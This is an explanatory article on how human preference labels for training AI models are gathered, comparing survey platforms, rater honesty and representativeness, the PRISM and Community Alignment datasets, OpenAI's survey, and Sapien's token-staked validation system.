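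A larger comparison from 2026 had similar results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the Prolific-funded preprint that found few AI agents outside Mechanical Turk, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Direct panels, which recruit their own members, did better on almost all measures of human data quality than marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers. Platforms that mix the two approaches came in between. Platform type had a several times larger effect than AI agents or people using language models for help did.

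Bradley, who runs Prolific, reports that if researchers keep only respondents who meet a 90 percent quality threshold, each one costs $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. These prices can't be compared with the $1.90 that Douglas and colleagues paid because the surveys and standards differ too much.

Prolific is a direct panel, and two of its employees co-wrote the preprint, according to Retraction Watch. Companies in this business have argued over such comparisons before. Douglas and colleagues recount that researchers linked to Prolific published a study in which Prolific came out best. CloudResearch objected that the researchers had switched off many of its filters, and they then added a second study with the filters on. In Douglas and colleagues' own data, the gap between Prolific and CloudResearch was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and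 other traits. The independent evidence therefore supports vetting respondents more clearly than it supports any one company.

### Stable answers and honest ones

The last column of the table is the most relevant to a buyer of value labels because it concerns an opinion. Douglas and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the government should invest in green energy, then asked again 21 questions later. If the question had offered two equally popular answers, a correlation of 0.87 would mean that people repeated their choice about 94 percent of the time, and 0.54 would mean 77 percent. However, only minutes passed between the two questions, so some people may have remembered their first answer. The result doesn't show whether they would give the same answer a month later.

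Honesty is harder to test. Douglas and colleagues asked people whether they were colour-blind and included "red-blue" colour blindness, which doesn't exist, among the options. About 11 percent of people on Mechanical Turk failed this check, compared with 1.4 percent on Prolific. Such checks can detect false or careless statements of fact, but not whether someone who says they prefer answer A really does.

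Poor data can also be mistaken for an unusual opinion. On a five-point scale of belief in conspiracy theories, people on Mechanical Turk averaged 3.26, while the other four groups averaged between 2.43 and 2.61. Someone who clicks at random averages 3. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the Mechanical Turk group was more suspicious of the authorities, but some of its members may have answered without reading the questions.

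Some people who give bad data read the questions. Pew Research Center studied 62,639 survey respondents and found that 87 percent of those who gave bogus data did not rush. In the poll that used a crowdsourcing platform, bogus respondents took over three minutes longer than everyone else. Pew concluded that some of them were trying hard to give answers they thought would be acceptable. On a value question, such people would guess at the payer's opinion.

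### Who takes part

Different platforms also attract different people. Douglas and colleagues set no demographic quotas, and their Qualtrics respondents were 64 years old on average, while the students were under 19. In the father's case, many of the Qualtrics respondents may be wondering when they themselves will have to give up driving, and few of the students have an elderly parent. Women made up 68 percent of the Prolific sample and 36 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample.

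A payer can ask the platform to fill demographic quotas, but the raters may then be less attentive. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 people, found that samples with quotas were closer to the population in both demographics and attitudes, but their respondents were often less attentive, honest or careful. Putting two attention checks near the start of the survey improved answer quality without making the samples less representative. The developer could copy this cheaply by testing new raters on two comparisons with undisputed answers before showing them anything contested.

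Quotas guarantee a match only on the traits the payer chose, and a developer who pays anonymous wallets can't set quotas at all. People who sign up for online panels may differ from their neighbours in ways the quotas don't cover, such as how much time they spend at home. In a Pew comparison that Eckman and colleagues reproduce, even the best online sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points across 20 benchmarks. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American pollsters' association, AAPOR, as advising against any claim of "representativeness" for volunteer samples.

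### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets show what a deliberate effort to reach more people can achieve. PRISM, from 2024, collected comparisons from 1,500 people who talked with 21 language models, mostly about topics on which values differ. Meta's Community Alignment followed in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind it, compares both with the data that Anthropic released in 2022:

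| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM, 2024 | Community Alignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 requests |

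Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from just 28 people. The last row matters most for value labels, because a dataset with one rater per request can't show disagreement. Ten raters give only a rough estimate. If 80 percent of people prefer answer A in the father's case, the share among ten randomly chosen raters will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

Meta's raters earned at least $28 an hour, and the project still needed extensive checks. Raters first completed ten training tasks, including attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the request. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave. Raters also explained many of their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations for quality, so a rater with an unusual opinion could presumably pass by giving a good reason. Groups of 500 raters could start the main work only once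 they had passed 85 percent of their attention tests and at least 85 percent of the explanations were of medium or high quality. Meta removed more than 350 people in all, some for pasting in text or because auditors suspected they had used AI.

Recruiting a representative group of raters was harder than getting them to pay attention. Meta wanted the raters in each country to mirror the people there who use AI chatbots, and gave the labelling company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The final group was far from those targets, even after a second round of recruitment aimed at people the first had missed. In India, 69 percent of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and many didn't finish. The instructions were in English, so all raters had to know some of the language. To balance the groups by age, gender and ethnicity,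 Meta had to leave out about four in ten raters.

### What raters can choose from

Even a perfect sample of honest raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. To study this, Meta's researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to their mother, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to differ in values, such as how much weight they gave to religion, authority and the ties between parents and children. The fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

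People's choices varied widely within each country, but 21 language models all leaned the same way when they answered the requests in English. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of four answers from the same model leaned towards traditional values or towards putting security first.

The 41 percent may exaggerate how out of touch the models are, because it leaves out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama answer. Many people were evidently happy with that answer, which Americans chose 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. The researchers excluded these choices because the standard answer usually expressed the same values as one of the other three and would have skewed the results.

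The finding matters for the father's case, where a rater may think that children should defer to their father and that the family should decide together. If both answers present a trade-off between one man's safety and his independence, this rater has to pick the less bad one, and the label doesn't record the objection. Meta addressed this by asking a model for several answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the chance that a set of four included a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. This costs almost nothing, and no payment rule could achieve the same.

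### OpenAI's survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that respondents largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

The questions came from OpenAI, which explains in a later article that it built the requests around Model Spec principles that people could see as subjective, such as fairness and presenting different points of view. People who agree with a company's answers might still have wanted it to ask different questions.

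Besides choosing between answers, survey participants rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Positive numbers were for things the model should do, negative numbers were for things it should avoid, and larger numbers in either direction meant the participant cared more. In the father's case, someone could give "mention a driving assessment" a 4 and "tell her to take away the keys" a −9. These ratings capture strength of feeling, which an ordinary comparison leaves out, but a rater who wants to steer the model can write 10 every time. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these, so the data don't show how many people shared them.

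Using opinions to revise a written rule has an advantage over feeding them into a reward model, because staff can read an objection and judge its merit even if only a few people raised it. In a reward model, the same objection only lowers a score slightly. However, staff revising a rule can also ignore an objection.

### How much a rater's background explains

The YouGov survey suggests that background doesn't largely determine people's opinions, at least for everyday requests, so recruiting a few people from each group may not correct for a lopsided crowd. Meta's researchers measured values on two scales that social scientists had developed to explain differences between countries. On these scales, preferences about chatbot answers varied little between the five countries but a great deal within each one. Knowing that a rater is Brazilian rather than French would hardly help to predict their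 choice. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were ordinary and not political, so nationality may matter more for questions about religion or abortion.

A trait such as age can explain little of the disagreement among raters and still change the result. Suppose 90 percent of people under 50 prefer A in the father's case, but only 70 percent of older people do, and the two groups are equally large. Age then accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in answers, and most of the disagreement is within each age group. Yet a crowd of only younger raters would produce a score gap of 2.20 between the two answers, while a crowd of only older raters would produce a gap of 0.85. The developer therefore needs enough people from both groups to capture the differences within each.

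Eckman and colleagues describe a way to correct the balance afterwards by copying labels from the group with too few raters. If two groups should be equally represented but an item has six labels from one and three from the other, each of the three counts twice. The copies add no new opinions, so if those three people are unusual for their group, the correction gives their views too much weight.

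### What volunteers delivered

Unpaid contributors have no financial reason to rush through tasks. OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, recruited more than 13,000 volunteers online to write and rate conversations for training a chatbot. In the project's survey of contributors, about 89 percent were men and the median age was 26. The researchers warned that the data would reflect these people's values and interests. In the father's case, half of such a crowd would be 26 or younger, an age at which few people have had to discuss driving with an ageing parent.

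The effect of relying on volunteers is easier to see in language than in values. Anyone could contribute in their own language, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the result as mostly English and Spanish. A volunteer project depends on which speakers choose to contribute, while a paying project can offer more money for Hindi or Italian, as Meta's did in effect by hiring raters in India and Italy.

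Unpaid participants aren't always attentive either. The students in Douglas and colleagues' study took part for course credit, and only 53 percent gave usable responses, a smaller share than on Prolific. About 18 percent of the students who began the survey gave only partial answers. Recruiting the students took 14 weeks, compared with a few days on the paid platforms. But they may have been fulfilling a course requirement, and people who join a project because they believe in it may well be more careful.

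### Whether the labels make a better model

None of these platform comparisons trained a model, so they don't measure how much a more attentive crowd improves a chatbot. The best-known evidence that paid labels work at all comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained on such labels to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But OpenAI used about 40 screened contractors for the project and also hired the people who judged the answers. The project shows that training on labels can make a model much better by its raters' standards, but not that labels from an open crowd would work as well.

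Meta's researchers trained Llama models on choices made by GPT-4o, not by their 3,603 raters. GPT-4o picked the answer that best fitted a given set of values, and also judged the trained models' results. With one common training method, the smaller model learned to favour traditional values when trained on deliberately varied answers, and beat the original in 81 percent of comparisons. When trained on answers sampled in the usual way, it won 49 percent, no better than chance. This is good evidence that the set of answers to choose from limits what a model can learn. It doesn't show how well the raters' own labels would work, because people are less consistent than GPT-4o applying a single definition.

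Eckman and colleagues' experiment with five designs of one labelling task is a more direct test, because they also trained models on each set of labels. The models' accuracy ranged from 77 to 80 percent for offensive language and from 68 to 70 percent for hate speech, so the layout of the task made a difference of two or three points. The study measured accuracy against other people's labels, though, so a model could score well and still miss what those people missed.

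### Sapien and paying in tokens

Some companies, including Sahara AI, pay their crowds in their own tokens and make raters risk some of them on their judgements. Sapien has published more than most about its rules and how they changed. Its chief executive, Rowan Stone, said in an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Sapien* that the company had 1.9 million registered contributors in more than 110 countries.

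Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes an early version of the system. Before taking on complex tasks, raters had to lock up a deposit of the company's SAPIEN tokens. A higher-ranked member then reviewed the work. Raters earned a reward if it passed and could lose part of the deposit if it failed. Repeated poor work or mistaken reviews could cost up to 25 percent of the deposit, and fraud could cost all of it.

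The deposit also raised pay. Someone who locked up 250 tokens for 30 days earned 0.4 percent more per task, while someone who locked up 2,500 for a year earned 50 percent more. Two raters could receive very different amounts for identical work because one was richer or more willing to tie up money.

A newer version replaces the single reviewer with a vote. In *Proof of Quality*, Stone (2026) explains that several validators put down deposits and judge the work separately. They vote in secret and reveal their answers afterwards, as in Buterin's SchellingCoin, and the system weights each answer by the size of the validator's deposit. Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality* states the payment rule: "Aligned validators earn rewards, others are slashed." The page presents the system as "a trust layer for subjective tasks" and lists people who collect feedback for training AI models among its intended customers.

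Suppose the developer used this system for the father's case. Four validators prefer A and deposit 100 tokens each, and one prefers B and deposits 500. B wins by 500 to 400, and the four lose part of their deposits even though they are the majority. Stone acknowledges that wealthy participants could dominate and describes several remedies under study. One would cap each validator's share of the total. With a cap of 30 percent, the large deposit would count as 270, and A would win. Another would give each extra token less weight. If each vote counted as the square root of its deposit, A would win by 40 to about 22.

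Both remedies fail if the wealthy validator spreads the 500 tokens over five accounts. B wins again, by 500 to 400 under the cap and by 50 to 40 under the square-root rule. Stone's answer is to make validators first earn "skills" by doing work that others approve, so that each fake account takes work to set up. On questions of value, this requirement may also keep out honest people. If other members approve only the answers they agree with, someone with unusual views on family duty might never qualify.

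Stone also argues that hidden voting makes agreement "genuine independent judgment". Hiding votes prevents copying, which has happened on Bittensor, a blockchain network where validators score the work of AI models and earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. Because the scores were public, some validators copied them instead of testing the models, and the network's developers introduced a delay before scores became visible. But validators who can't see one another's votes can still guess which answer will win, or agree on one in a private chat. Sapien's permanent blockchain record would include their votes but not their reasons for them.

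### What Sapien changed in 2026

According to Stone, Sapien had previously tried reputation scores, but people could build up a good score over weeks and then cheat on one valuable task. It had also tried internal reviewers, who passed disputed cases up the line until the process became slow and expensive. The company still couldn't prove that any of the answers were right. In a later announcement, Sapien wrote that it had learned over two years and 195 million tasks "how difficult it is to measure quality reliably at scale".

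The new system began with factual work. In March 2026, Sapien reported that validators on its first live project judged whether existing image labels should be kept. By May, Sapien had made deposits optional, letting each customer decide whether validators had to risk money. It said it would concentrate on highly skilled work in fields such as security, robotics and medical imaging. People who had joined to earn money from simple weekly tasks learned that those tasks would not return in their old form.

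Under the current rules in Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, the customer also writes the criteria for quality. Validators score each item from 0 to 100 against those criteria, and the system combines their scores into one. As with detailed labelling guidelines, validators apply the customer's standard instead of their own opinions.

The evidence that Sapien's system works comes from the company itself. Sapien says that in a pilot on 250 labels from the car industry, it found all nine errors and reduced human review by 74 percent. Nine errors are too few to establish a reliable rate, since a system that catches only 72 percent of errors would find all nine about one time in 20. The company has also promised a Tesla or $25,000 to the first of five robotics and AI teams whose data its system can't handle within three days. Before the three days begin, both sides must agree on targets and obtain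 experts' reference answers, which is possible for a robot's training data but not for an opinion about the father.

Sapien increasingly expects AI models to do the reviewing. It describes a method in which ten experts judge a small number of items, and their answers are used to test AI judges that then review up to 100 million more. Sapien says people's role is to "define what good means" and decide which trade-offs are acceptable. In the father's case, that decision is the whole task, and the ten experts would make it instead of the crowd.
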